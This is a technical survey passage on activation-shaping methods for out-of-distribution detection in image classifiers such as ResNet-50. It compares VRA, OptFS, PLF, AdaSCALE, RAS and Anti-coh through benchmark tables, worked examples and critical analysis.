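The thresholds are quantiles of each unit's activations on ID data, and Xu and colleagues chose the settings by testing on images of random noise. These are the FPR95 results with the energy score on ResNet-50 and the original ImageNet test:

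| OOD test set | ReAct (%) | VRA (%) | VRA+ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 20.38 | 15.70 | 15.48 |
| SUN | 24.20 | 26.94 | 23.50 |
| Places | 33.85 | 37.85 | 34.62 |
| Textures | 47.30 | 21.47 | 19.66 |
| Average | 31.43 | 25.49 | 23.31 |

Most of the improvement over clipping comes from Textures, where DICE and ASH-S also did much better than ReAct. On SUN and Places, VRA is slightly worse than clipping alone. VRA+ recovers most of that loss, which suggests that raising the middle values helps. Its average is still about the same as ASH-S's (22.80%) and worse than SCALE's (20.05%), although neither of those methods was derived by optimisation.

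To see how well the exact formula would do if the densities were known, Xu and colleagues also estimated both densities from all the ID and OOD data and applied the resulting g directly. On ImageNet, FPR95 fell to 3.50% and AUROC was 99.31%. When they estimated the densities from a random 1% of the data, FPR95 was 13.09% and AUROC was 96.89%.

They read these figures as a sign that better approximations could bring large gains. But the histograms came from the same images as the test, so the function may have partly fitted those images. The rise in FPR95 from 3.50% to 13.09% with less data also suggests this. Even 1% of a set of 10,000 images contains about 200,000 activations, which is plenty for estimating one density shared by all units. The sample is small only if each of the 2,048 units has its own histogram of about 100 activations. In that case, the near-perfect result comes from 2,048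 separate functions fitted to the test data, and a single curve for all units may not come close to it.

### One hundred multipliers

VRA's objective is defined on activations and does not include the weights that turn them into logits. Zhao, Xu and colleagues add these weights in *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024). Their method, OptFS, looks for the function that best separates the maximum logits of ID and OOD inputs.

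They take the range between the 0.1 and 99.9 percentiles of the training activations and divide it into K = 100 intervals of equal width. On ResNet-50 the range runs from 0 to 3.88, so each interval is about 0.04 wide. For a given input, they find the class with the highest logit and define Iₖ as the sum of the contributions to that logit from all units whose activations fall in interval k. Apart from the bias and the few activations outside the range, the maximum logit is I₁ + I₂ + … + I₁₀₀.

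Shaping multiplies every activation in interval k by a number θₖ, so the maximum logit becomes Σₖ θₖIₖ. Finding the best shaping function then means finding 100 numbers. This formula assumes that the same class has the highest logit before and after shaping. On ResNet-50, shaping changed the top class for 6.8% of sampled training images, but a version that allowed for such changes gave almost identical results.

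Let a be the list of average interval contributions for ID inputs and b the same list for OOD inputs. The task is to choose θ so as to

maximise Σₖ θₖ(aₖ − bₖ), subject to √(Σₖ θₖ²) = √K

Zhao and colleagues fix the length of θ at √K, its length when every multiplier is 1 and the activations are left unchanged. The best θ then points in the same direction as a − b. There would be no best θ without this constraint, because multiplying every θₖ by 10 would make the gap ten times wider. If the biases are zero, that scaling leaves the order of the maximum logits unchanged.

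In practice b is unknown, so OptFS leaves it out and uses

θ = √K · a / ‖a‖

where ‖a‖ is the length of a. This needs only ID data. An invented case with three intervals shows how the two solutions compare:

| Interval | ID contribution a | OOD contribution b | Difference a − b | θ with OOD data | θ from ID data alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.50 | −0.38 |
| Middle | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.65 | 1.51 |
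| High | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.76 |

The gap between the average maximum logits is 0.80 with no shaping, 1.82 with the best multipliers and 1.70 with those from ID data alone, so ignoring b reduces the gap only slightly here.

### Can the OOD term be dropped?

Zhao and colleagues argue that ignoring b should be safe in general, because subtracting it should hardly change the direction of a. OOD inputs that are hard to detect resemble ID inputs, so b points in nearly the same direction as a. OOD inputs that are easy to detect have low maximum logits, so b is short.

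The tests used ResNet-50 and eight OOD sets, including ImageNet-O, whose images were chosen because they fool ImageNet classifiers, and MNIST, which contains handwritten digits.

| OOD test set | Length of b relative to a | Cosine of the angle between a and b | AUROC, θ with OOD data (%) | AUROC, θ from ID data alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 0.48 | 0.97 | 96.53 | 96.63 |
| MNIST | 0.42 | 0.84 | 99.32 | 99.34 |
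| Species | 0.72 | 0.99 | 78.69 | 78.59 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.91 | 0.99 | 70.19 | 59.33 |

The two versions differ by less than half a point of AUROC on seven of the eight sets. But on the eighth, ImageNet-O, leaving out b lowers AUROC by almost 11 points.

The argument is weak for hard OOD inputs. When a and b have almost the same direction and length, they nearly cancel, and even a small angle between them can determine the direction of a − b. Based on the figures in the table, a − b is about 12 degrees from a for iNaturalist but roughly 50 degrees from it for ImageNet-O. So the approximation works when OOD inputs already have clearly lower logits, but can fail otherwise.

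### What the multipliers look like

With iNaturalist as the OOD set, the multipliers that Zhao and colleagues obtained for ResNet-50 look much like ReAct and VRA in the middle and at the top. They also look like BFAct, a method by Kong and Li that borrows a smooth filter from signal processing:

g(z) = z / √(1 + (z/t)^(2N))

Here t acts as the ceiling and N controls how sharply the function bends. With N = 1, BFAct fits its common description as a smooth form of clipping, because large activations level off at t. But Zhao and colleagues tested it with N = 2, which makes large activations shrink again. If t = 1, for example, an activation of 1 becomes 0.71, but an activation of 4 becomes 0.25.

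OptFS differs from earlier rules by giving low activations negative multipliers, whereas ReAct leaves them unchanged and VRA sets them to zero. Zhao and colleagues traced the negative multipliers to the weights for the top class. On ResNet-50, these weights tend to be negative where activations are below 0.5, and they are more negative on average for ID inputs than for OOD inputs.

Suppose the low activations contribute −4 to an ID input's top logit and −2 to an OOD input's. Setting them to zero raises the logits by 4 and 2, which widens the gap between them by 2. Flipping their sign raises the logits by 8 and 4, which widens the gap by 4. The measurement also supports the earlier suggestion that DICE and the light pruning in ASH-P gain from removing negative contributions.

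The falling multipliers at the top are harder to interpret because the "optimal" shape depends on how the activation range is divided into intervals. OptFS limits the sum of the squared multipliers, which counts every interval equally regardless of how many activations it contains. Large activations are rare, so the top intervals contribute little to the average ID logit, and the ID-only formula gives them small multipliers for that reason alone. If each interval held the same number of activations, the top ones would contribute the most, because ID inputs combine large activations with large weights there. The same formula would then probably amplify the largest activations.

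Fine detail in the curve doesn't seem to matter much. Zhao and colleagues found that most of the improvement came with ten intervals or fewer, and that even one interval gave an "extremely large jump" over plain energy. With one interval, the method only removes activations outside the range. On ResNet-50 the range starts at zero, so the method removes only activations above 3.88, about two per image. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' tests, in which very light clipping helped a lot.

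### Separating distributions instead of averages

*A Variational Information Theoretic Approach to Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mondal, Jiang and Sundaramoorthi, 2025) replaces the gap in averages with a measure of how much two whole distributions differ. The *Information-Theoretic Framework*, mentioned earlier with clipping, is an expanded version of this paper.

In their theory the shaped activation z̃ is random. Given z, it follows a normal distribution with mean μ(z) and a standard deviation that can also depend on z. The mean corresponds to g in the other methods. Let Y record whether the input is ID or OOD. The loss to minimise is

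−KL(out‖in) − KL(in‖out) + α[I(z; z̃) − βI(z̃; Y)]

KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/q) under p. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become easier to tell apart. Here it compares the distributions of z̃ for OOD and ID inputs. I is mutual information, which measures how much information one quantity carries about another. The part in square brackets, known as the information bottleneck, favours a z̃ that carries little information about z but keeps its information about Y. α sets how strongly this part regularises the result.

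A simple case shows why the extra term is necessary. Let z be normal with standard deviation 1 for both groups, with means 1 apart, and let z̃ be Wz plus noise of standard deviation 1. The two divergences add up to W²/(1 + W²), which is 0.5 for W = 1 and 0.9 for W = 3. This sum keeps rising towards 1 as W grows, so there is no best W. The information that z̃ carries about z is ½ log(1 + W²), which is 0.35 for W = 1 and 1.15 for W = 3 and grows without limit. Weighing the divergences against this information gives a finite best W.

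The full problem has no closed-form solution, so Mondal and colleagues treat the units as independent, assume a normal ID distribution and run gradient descent from μ(z) = z for several possible OOD distributions. Strong regularisation gives the flattened, clipping-like curve described earlier, while weaker regularisation makes the curve turn downwards at large values, much like OptFS. If the OOD distribution has heavy tails, the curve also jumps between the small values it sets to zero and those it keeps, as in VRA.

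In another experiment, they added increasing amounts of noise to ImageNet photographs and treated the noisy images as OOD. The best function was more regularised when the images were noisier. They therefore suggest that ReAct suits noisy OOD data with a roughly normal distribution, and that VRA and ASH assume heavier tails.

This offers a way to compare the methods, but it explains less than the matching shapes suggest. The theory can't show that reshaping an activation makes it more informative about whether an input is OOD, because no function of z can increase the KL divergence between the two groups. Any reversible function without noise leaves the divergence unchanged. The theory does show which differences between values to keep when some information must be discarded. The loss also stays the same if z̃ changes sign or shifts by a constant, so it doesn't determine whether ID inputs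 get the higher values.

Shaping can still help in practice because the final layer's weighted sum loses some of the information in the activations. Mondal and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover the score.

They turn the theory into a detector by fitting a piecewise linear function, PLF, that can approximate all of the derived shapes. It has seven settings, which they tuned on noise images for ImageNet. These results are for ResNet-50, averaged over the eight OOD sets that Zhao and colleagues used:

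| Rule | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, no shaping | 60.97 | 81.01 |
| BFAct | 43.87 | 86.01 |
| ReAct | 42.29 | 86.54 |
| OptFS | 39.75 | 88.56 |
| VRA | 37.97 | 88.58 |
| PLF | 35.82 | 89.36 |
| ASH-S | 34.70 | 90.25 |

OptFS uses ID data to solve its optimisation problem exactly, but does no better than VRA's two thresholds on this network. Its main advantage is on other architectures. PLF is the best of the rules that treat each activation separately, but it can take nearly the same shape as ReAct or VRA, so its lead may come from having more settings rather than from the theory. ASH-S, which uses the whole vector, still does slightly better than PLF.

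### One curve for 2,048 units

OptFS and PLF apply the same function to every unit, which can hide differences between units. Suppose unit A is usually at 0.3 for ID inputs and 1.0 for OOD inputs, and unit B is the reverse. Each unit separates the two groups well, but pooling their values gives the same distribution for both groups. The density ratio is then 1 everywhere, so VRA's formula leaves the activations unchanged.

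VRA avoids part of this problem by setting thresholds for each unit. On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues got an FPR95 of 17.74% this way and 19.44% with fixed thresholds. The benefit on CIFAR-100 may be smaller than the drop they report, from 56.35% to 47.12%, because 47.12% is also their figure for VRA with ODIN, a different score computed after slightly altering the input image. Their figure for VRA with energy is 53.24%.

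Separate thresholds for each unit may not have mattered on ImageNet. Zhao and colleagues ran VRA with the same thresholds, 0.5 and 1.0, for every unit, and their results on the four original test sets match the published ones to two decimal places.

Knowing the OOD data also seems to help much less when all units share one function. It made almost no difference to OptFS on seven of the eight sets, but it brought VRA's formula close to perfect detection. The two methods have different objectives, which could also contribute to this gap, but the gap is consistent with the near-perfect result having relied on a separate function for each unit.

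### A wider gap is not a better ranking

VRA and OptFS both widen a gap between averages, but AUROC depends on how often an ID input scores above an OOD input. A few extreme values can move an average a long way while changing few of those comparisons. For example, the OptFS multipliers computed with the OOD data were designed to give the widest gap, but their AUROC on iNaturalist was slightly lower than that of the multipliers computed without it (96.53% against 96.63%).

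If the activations were independent and the score could be any sum of functions of them, standard statistical theory would give a different answer from VRA's. The best ranking would come from adding up log(p_in(z)/p_out(z)) over the units. VRA's correction, 1 − p_out(z)/p_in(z), is close to this when the ratio is near 1 and far from it when the ratio is large:

| p_out/p_in | VRA's correction (λ = 1) | log(p_in/p_out) |
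|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | −1.50 | −0.92 |
| 20 | −19.00 | −3.00 |

Under VRA's formula, one activation with a ratio of 20 cancels 38 activations with a ratio of 0.5. With the logarithm, it cancels between four and five of them. Clipping and zeroing limit such extreme corrections, which may be partly why these crude approximations work as well as they do. But real activations are correlated, so the logarithm isn't exactly right either.

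VRA's objective also doesn't match the detector's score, because it widens the gap in average activation while the energy score depends on weighted sums of activations. Xu and colleagues tried adding an unweighted sum of shaped activations to the energy score, with each activation z in that sum reshaped to −z² + cz, where c is a constant. This variant, VRA++, reached an average FPR95 of 18.63% on ResNet-50, compared with 23.31% for VRA+.

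### The missing density

Every derivation also requires some information about OOD inputs. VRA's formula contains p_out, which in practice is replaced by a choice of thresholds. OptFS drops the OOD term and does much worse on ImageNet-O as a result. Mondal and colleagues have to assume a distribution, and their own histograms show that the assumption doesn't always hold. On ResNet-50 the activations roughly fit a normal ID distribution and a heavier-tailed OOD one, but on MobileNet-v2 even the ID activations look far from normal. PLF still works well on MobileNet-v2.

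Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, measured how much the choice of stand-in for OOD data matters. They tuned several detectors on noise images, on ID images with small adversarial changes, and on ID classes that they had left out when training extra networks. The table compares the results with those from tuning on real OOD photographs. It gives the average AUROC over five OpenOOD test sets for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. VRA here includes the added constant.

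| Rule | Number of settings | Tuned on noise (%) | Tuned on adversarial images (%) | Tuned on held-out classes (%) | Tuned on real OOD photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 1 | 87.2 | 85.0 | 86.6 | 87.2 |
| VRA | 3 | 82.3 | 83.2 | 85.2 | 88.0 |
| PLF | 7 | 84.5 | 84.2 | 86.4 | 87.9 |

VRA and PLF beat ReAct, which simply clips activations, only when they could be tuned on real OOD photographs. With each of the three substitutes for those photographs, ReAct had the highest average. Xu and colleagues also tuned VRA on noise, and their version did better than ReAct, but they used other test sets and chose from a short list of values, which limits how badly the tuning can go wrong. A more flexible function can come closer to the ideal shape for a known kind of OOD input, but it can also fit the tuning data more closely when that data differs from the OOD inputs the detector later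 receives.

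## What is gained by adapting the rule to each input?

Shaping also becomes more flexible when the rule depends on something measured from each input. SCALE does this through the factor r, which is low when a few units hold most of the activation, but it uses the same percentile for every input. AdaSCALE varies the percentile according to how stable the strongest activations are. Ranked Activation Shift (RAS) discards an input's activation values and keeps only their order. Anti-coherence regularized absolute scaling (Anti-coh) shrinks the multiplier when a large share of the contributions count against the predicted class.

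### Stability under small changes

AdaSCALE starts from an observation about ResNet-50. When a few pixels of an image change, the strongest activations shift more on average for OOD images than for ImageNet photographs. *AdaSCALE* suggests that familiar images activate units through learned patterns, which are stable, while the strong activations of unfamiliar images are more arbitrary. The method works as follows:

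1. Run the image through the network and record its activations h.
2. Compute the gradient of the top logit with respect to every pixel value. Take the 5% of values with the smallest gradients and change each by 0.5 in the direction that raises the logit.
3. Run the altered image through the network to get new activations h′.
4. Add up |h′ᵢ − hᵢ| over the strongest 1% of units in h. Call this Q.
5. Compute Q′ = 10Q + C, where C is the sum of h′ᵢ over the strongest 5% of units in h.
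6. Find F, the fraction of ID validation images whose Q′ is no higher than this one.
7. Set p = p_min + (1 − F)(p_max − p_min) and compute r at that percentile.

AdaSCALE-A then multiplies the activations by exp(r), as SCALE does. AdaSCALE-L multiplies the logits by r² instead.

On ResNet-50, p_min is 80 and p_max is 85. If 30% of the validation images have a Q′ no higher than the new image's, p is 83.5. The range is narrow, but small changes in p can have a large effect because r is exponentiated. In the Gaussian model of activations used to justify SCALE, moving an ID-like input from p = 80 to p = 85 raises exp(r) from about 9.6 to 16.9.

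The main benefit should come from OOD inputs without spikes. Suppose an OOD input has the same activations as the invented ID vector. SCALE with the top two units gives both inputs a multiplier of 16.9, so it can't separate them. If the OOD input's activations shift a lot, AdaSCALE might compute r from the top four units, which would lower its multiplier to 4.7.

These are the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The near-OOD sets are NINCO, ImageNet-O and SSB-Hard, and the far-OOD sets include iNaturalist and Textures.

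| Detector | Near-OOD FPR95 (%) | Near-OOD AUROC (%) | Far-OOD FPR95 (%) | Far-OOD AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 75.32 | 64.52 | 42.72 | 88.09 |
| OptFS | 69.66 | 70.97 | 25.66 | 93.87 |
| SCALE | 67.76 | 74.20 | 21.44 | 95.39 |
| AdaSCALE-A | 58.98 | 78.98 | 17.84 | 96.14 |
| AdaSCALE-L | 59.84 | 78.62 | 17.92 | 96.12 |

The abstract reports relative reductions in FPR95 of 14.94% and 21.67% compared with OptFS across eight architectures. The drops are smaller in percentage points, averaging 10.7 on near-OOD sets and 8.3 on far-OOD sets.

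### Is it really the shift?

Replacing Q′ with simpler quantities shows where the gain comes from. SCALE is the case in which p is always 85.

| What sets the percentile | Near-OOD FPR95 (%) | Far-OOD FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (SCALE) | 67.76 | 21.44 |
| Sum of the strongest activations, original image | 65.11 | 19.76 |
| Sum over the same units, altered image (C) | 70.39 | 21.40 |
| Shift only (Q) | 59.43 | 19.70 |
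| Shift and C together (Q′) | 58.97 | 17.84 |

The shift produces most of the near-OOD improvement. The method in the second row improves far-OOD detection about as much as the shift does, without needing an altered image. It lowers the percentile for images with very strong top activations, so it probably detects the same spikes that ReAct clips.

The role of C is less clear. *AdaSCALE* says that C offsets Q to prevent extreme multipliers. In the algorithm a high Q lowers the multiplier, but the paper's example reverses this, with an OOD input getting a larger multiplier than an ID input because its Q is high. Adding C does help in practice, lowering near-OOD FPR95 from 68.90% to 61.17% on average over eight architectures, although it makes little difference to near-OOD detection on ResNet-50.

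Q is a poor score overall when used directly, but it detects near-OOD inputs better than plain energy does, with an AUROC of 72.32% against 64.52%. On far-OOD inputs it reaches only 68.13%, against 88.09% for energy. A ResNet-50 trained to resist deliberately altered images shows a similar pattern. Its average Q was 1.78 times as high for SSB-Hard as for ImageNet, but only 1.14 times as high for iNaturalist, which the other detectors already handle well. Instability therefore seems to carry information that the logits and r mostly lack.

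Changes to the image help only if they are small and unimportant. Changing the 5% of pixel values with the largest gradients gives a near-OOD FPR95 of 67.31%, almost the same as SCALE, and changing every pixel gives 67.37%. Changing a random 5% gives 59.97%, so the gradient is hardly needed to choose which values to change.

AdaSCALE takes 2.91 times as long as SCALE when it selects pixels by gradient and 1.56 times as long when it selects them at random. Random selection is faster because it skips the gradient computation. It still needs a second forward pass, because the shift is a difference between two runs, although *AdaSCALE* says in one place that random pixels avoid this pass. The method needs few ID images. Estimating F from ten gave a near-OOD FPR95 of 59.69%, compared with 58.97% from 5,000.

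The percentile range needs more care. With p_max at 85, lowering p_min from 80 to 75 raises near-OOD AUROC from 78.98% to 81.68% but worsens far-OOD FPR95 from 17.84% to 19.86%. At 70, far-OOD FPR95 is 21.62%, slightly worse than SCALE's. A wider range gives the shift more influence, which helps only where the shift is the better signal. This may explain why AdaSCALE-A beat SCALE in one ResNet-50 rerun but not in another. Guglielmo and Masana got an average AUROC of 91.62% for AdaSCALE-A and 90.42% for SCALE. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which fixed p_min at 60, reported 88.85% and 90.24%.

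### Keeping only the order

RAS goes further than clipping or scaling by replacing every activation. Before deployment, it sorts the activations of each ID image from largest to smallest and averages the sorted lists into a profile μ, where μ₁ is the average largest activation, μ₂ the average second largest, and so on. For a new input, RAS replaces the largest activation with μ₁, the second largest with μ₂, and so on down to the smallest. It then computes the logits and the energy score as usual.

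If the ID vector from the ten-unit example is the profile, the OOD vector's 4.0 becomes 1.2, its 1.0 becomes 1.1, its 0.3 becomes 1.0, and so on. Both vectors then contain the same ten values, so with equal weights both score 6.5 and the detector can't tell them apart.

Unequal weights can separate an ID input from an OOD input. Suppose the class has a weight of 1 on five units and 0 on the others. Those five units are the five strongest in the ID input, but they rank 1st, 2nd, 6th, 7th and 8th in the OOD input.

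| Activations | ID logit | OOD logit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| After RAS | 5.0 | 3.5 |

Before RAS, the spike gave the OOD input the higher logit. After RAS, the logit depends only on whether the class's weights are larger on the highest-ranked units.

Guglielmo and Masana compare RAS with rescaling each vector to a standard length, and note that RAS gives every input the same reference values. The total activation, the length of the vector and r are therefore identical for all inputs, so running SCALE after RAS would multiply every input by the same number. Any separation between ID and OOD inputs after RAS must come from which units rank high and the class weights applied to them.

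The order of the activations evidently contains most of what the classifier needs, since ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy is 76.04% with the replaced values and 76.17% with the original ones. Using a separate profile for each predicted class did not improve detection, so the exact profile may matter less than using the same one for every input.

RAS has no settings to tune. It requires ID images but no labels, and a few held-out images are enough to improve on energy alone. Sorting adds little computation, and on a ResNet-18, RAS took 6% longer than energy alone.

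These are average FPR95 results on the OpenOOD sets, with ResNet-50 for ImageNet and ResNet-18 for the rest:

| ID data | Energy (%) | SCALE (%) | AdaSCALE-A (%) | RAS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.24 | 71.77 | 65.91 | 40.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.26 | 54.60 | 54.04 | 52.31 |
| ImageNet-200 | 45.01 | 38.89 | 36.45 | 36.70 |
| ImageNet | 50.46 | 34.02 | 29.95 | 40.92 |

RAS improves on energy in every row, including CIFAR-10, where scaling makes detection much worse. On ImageNet it is clearly worse than SCALE. Guglielmo and Masana say that RAS beats all the clipping, pruning and scaling methods in their main comparison except on ImageNet with ResNet-50. This is true for FPR95, but on AUROC, ASH-S and SCALE also beat RAS on ImageNet-200.

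### Raising weak activations also helps

RAS lowers some activations and raises others. To separate the two effects, Guglielmo and Masana tested one version that only lowers activations above the profile and another that only raises those below it. The table shows the change in average AUROC relative to plain energy, in percentage points.

| ID data | Lowering only | Raising only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
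| CIFAR-10 | +1.53 | +0.13 | +0.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | +1.16 | +0.88 | +1.53 |
| ImageNet-200 | +1.01 | +1.86 | +2.45 |
| ImageNet | +2.01 | +2.17 | +2.86 |

On ImageNet, where OOD inputs do have spikes, raising weak activations helps slightly more than lowering strong ones, which suggests that shaping does more than suppress spikes. On CIFAR-10, lowering strong activations alone works much better than the full method, which does both.

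The scores themselves reveal what changes. Here are their means and standard deviations, with the OOD figures averaged over the test sets:

| ID data | ID, energy | OOD, energy | ID, RAS | OOD, RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.09 ± 1.51 | 5.96 ± 1.69 | 8.67 ± 0.84 | 6.66 ± 1.27 |
| CIFAR-100 | 11.14 ± 3.75 | 7.60 ± 1.90 | 10.65 ± 1.84 | 8.50 ± 1.37 |
| ImageNet-200 | 13.99 ± 4.57 | 8.51 ± 2.23 | 13.34 ± 1.98 | 9.73 ± 1.58 |
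| ImageNet | 17.16 ± 4.38 | 12.31 ± 2.48 | 16.94 ± 3.12 | 12.55 ± 1.87 |

RAS narrows the gap between the means in all four cases, from 4.85 to 4.39 on ImageNet. Detection still improves because the spread shrinks more. VRA and OptFS aim to widen that gap, so RAS fits the variance arguments for BATS and DICE better.

Making an input look more like ID data doesn't by itself explain better detection, since RAS does that to OOD inputs as well. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* shows that, if no scores tie, the change in AUROC equals the fraction of ID-OOD pairs whose order the new rule corrects minus the fraction whose order it makes wrong. In its experiments, a rule that moved features towards those of training images improved AUROC on a held-out validation split but lowered it on the target benchmarks. The paper also proves that any fixed change to a score that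 alters the order of some inputs must worsen detection for some pair of ID and OOD distributions.

RAS lowers AUROC by 0.80 points on SSB-Hard but raises it on the other four ImageNet sets. An unfamiliar object that closely resembles a known one probably activates the same units in nearly the same order, and RAS cannot distinguish inputs when that order matches.

### Evidence against the predicted class

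Anti-coh keeps SCALE's multiplier but changes it in two ways. It first replaces each activation with its absolute value when computing r:

r_abs = Σ|hᵢ| / Σ|hᵢ|, where the lower sum includes only the magnitudes above their p-th percentile

When no activations are negative, r_abs equals r. But some newer networks do have negative activations, which cancel positive ones in the total and make r meaningless. For the activations (3, 1, −1, −2), the total is 1 and the top two sum to 4, so r is 0.25, although it was designed never to fall below 1. With absolute values, the total is 7 and the two largest sum to 5, so r_abs is 1.4. Setting negative activations to zero, as LTS does, also avoids the cancellation but discards the −2, which has the second-largest magnitude. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* found that OOD inputs to such networks have more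 extreme activations on both sides of zero, so the negative ones are worth counting.

The other change uses the contributions to the top logit. A contribution is coherent if the activation and its weight have the same sign, because it then raises the logit. Let P be the sum of the contributions that raise the logit and N the total size of those that lower it. Anti-coherence is

A = N / (P + N)

and the new multiplier is exp(r_abs − λA). Without a bias the logit is L = P − N, which means that L / (P + N) = 1 − 2A. A low A says that little of the evidence cancels out.

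Suppose two inputs both have a top logit of 2. The first has contributions of 2.0, 1.0, −0.5 and −0.5, and the second has 3.0, 0.5, −1.0 and −0.5. A is 0.25 for the first and 0.30 for the second. If r_abs is the same for both, the first input's score is about 1.2 times the second's when λ = 3, and about 1.8 times when λ = 12.

OOD inputs tended to have a higher A on all the networks tested. This can be consistent with the evidence from OptFS that low activations pulled the top logit down more for ID inputs, because A measures negative evidence as a share of the total rather than its amount. For example, if P = 10 and N = 4 for an ID input, and P = 5 and N = 2.5 for an OOD input, the ID input has more negative evidence but a lower A (0.29 against 0.33). Deleting negative contributions, as DICE does, uses the difference in amount, while Anti-coh uses the difference in share.

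The table separates the two changes on ImageNet, averaged over five OpenOOD sets. Swin-B and ViT-B/16 are transformers whose activations can be negative.

| Network | AUROC, SCALE (%) | AUROC, absolute values only (%) | AUROC, Anti-coh (%) | FPR95, SCALE (%) | FPR95, Anti-coh (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90.24 | 90.24 | 90.65 | 38.97 | 38.65 |
| Swin-B | 63.58 | 77.51 | 83.29 | 87.50 | 61.39 |
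| ViT-B/16 | 68.31 | 81.59 | 82.92 | 72.90 | 63.18 |
| Average of ten networks | 71.28 | 83.14 | 85.81 | 70.39 | 52.76 |

Most of the average gain comes from repairing r. On ResNet-50, where r needs no repair, Anti-coh barely outperforms SCALE. On the transformers, Anti-coh still performs worse than methods that compare an input with training data. One such method, CADRef, splits features by the same sign rule but measures how far each group is from its training average. It reaches 87.24% AUROC on Swin-B.

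CIFAR-10 is the more interesting test of anti-coherence, because the ResNet-18 there has no negative activations. AUROC was 86.21% for SCALE, 89.64% for plain energy and 91.62% for Anti-coh, although Anti-coh's FPR95 of 40.68% was no better than energy's 40.38%. The selected settings were p = 50 and λ = 12. At p = 50, the stronger half of the units must hold at least half of the activation, so r_abs lies between 1 and 2 and exp(r_abs) can vary at most 2.7-fold. For a positive logit, A runs from 0 to 0.5, so exp(−12A) can vary about 400-fold. Anti-coh therefore does well on CIFAR-10 largely because it makes little use of concentration, the signal that worsens SCALE's results there.

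The gain didn't carry over to CIFAR-100, where Anti-coh's AUROC of 79.38% was below SCALE's 80.64% and about equal to energy's 79.48%. The paper suggests that the network may have learned weak features because the dataset has few images per class. That could explain why most detectors do worse on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, but not why SCALE helps there and Anti-coh doesn't. Anti-coh needs no ID statistics or gradients once it is running, but its developers chose p and λ on validation data that included OOD images.

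### One explanation or several?

| Method | Information used beyond the plain logits | ID images needed to run it | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE | Concentration | None | One sum over the strongest units |
| AdaSCALE | Concentration and stability | About ten | A second forward pass, and usually a gradient |
| RAS | Rank order, with the original values discarded | A small unlabelled set | Sorting |
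| Anti-coh | Concentration and signs of contributions | None | Sums over the top class's contributions |

RAS removes every difference in concentration and still beats plain energy in all four of its main tests, so concentration can't fully explain why shaping works. Rank order can't fully explain it either, because SCALE's AUROC on ImageNet with ResNet-50 is almost four points higher than that of RAS. The difference most likely comes from the values that RAS discards.

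The methods also fail on different datasets. RAS slightly worsens detection on SSB-Hard, while AdaSCALE-A raises AUROC there from SCALE's 77.35% to 81.68%. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, RAS and Anti-coh improve on energy's AUROC, while AdaSCALE-A falls below it. This suggests that the methods don't all measure the same thing with different amounts of noise, since their rankings would then probably be more consistent across datasets.

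The signals could still share a cause. An input that lacks the familiar features of its predicted class may have the wrong units at the top of its ranking, more contributions that cancel out, and strong activations that depend on accidental details of the image. The first two follow fairly directly from the Familiarity Hypothesis, the third less so. To check for a shared cause, one could measure all the signals on the same images and test whether each still helps once the others are known. Among the three papers, only AdaSCALE has an ablation that comes close to this test. In it, the shift improves near-OOD detection well beyond what r and the logits achieve together.

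## Which scores benefit from shaping, and can the methods be combined?

Almost every result so far uses the energy score. Shaping changes the logits, and the same change can affect one score greatly and another not at all. Suppose a three-class network gives the logits (5, 3, 1), and a shaping rule either lowers every logit by 2 or doubles every logit. The last column shows ODIN, which computes MSP after dividing the logits by a large constant T, usually 1,000. ODIN often also alters the image slightly before the network processes it.

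| Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy | ODIN, image unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 1) | 0.867 | 5 | 5.14 | 0.33400 |
| Lowered by 2: (3, 1, −1) | 0.867 | 3 | 3.14 | 0.33400 |
| Doubled: (10, 6, 2) | 0.982 | 10 | 10.02 | 0.33467 |

As before, a common shift moves energy and maximum logit by the full amount but leaves MSP unchanged.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) points out that the logits below the top one also affect energy and MSP in opposite directions. Raising the second logit from 3 to 4 increases energy from 5.14 to 5.33 but reduces MSP from 0.867 to 0.721.

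ODIN behaves like MSP under a common shift. With such a large T the softmax is almost linear, and for K classes the score is approximately

(1/K) · (1 + (top logit − average logit)/T)

ODIN therefore compares the top logit with the average of all the logits, whereas MSP depends mostly on the top logit's closest rivals.

Doubling the logits changes every score. For MSP, it is the same as halving the temperature, the number that divides the logits before the softmax. A factor that differs between inputs gives each input its own temperature. If only two classes are in contention, MSP ranks inputs by the gap between their two logits, and after scaling it ranks them by the gap times the factor. Djurisic and colleagues write in a footnote that scaling the logits doesn't affect the softmax output. With zero biases, scaling keeps the predicted class the same but changes its probability.

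So if clipping mainly lowers all of an OOD input's logits together, it should help energy far more than MSP. Scaling should help both.

### ReAct and ASH with other scores

These results are for ResNet-50 on the original ImageNet test. The starting values differ slightly between the two methods because Djurisic and colleagues reran the baselines.

| Method | Score | FPR95 before (%) | FPR95 after (%) | AUROC before (%) | AUROC after (%) |
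|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | MSP | 66.95 | 58.28 | 81.99 | 87.06 |
| ReAct | ODIN | 56.48 | 44.10 | 85.41 | 90.70 |
| ReAct | Energy | 58.41 | 31.43 | 86.17 | 92.95 |
| ASH-B, p = 65 | MSP | 64.76 | 37.86 | 82.82 | 90.90 |
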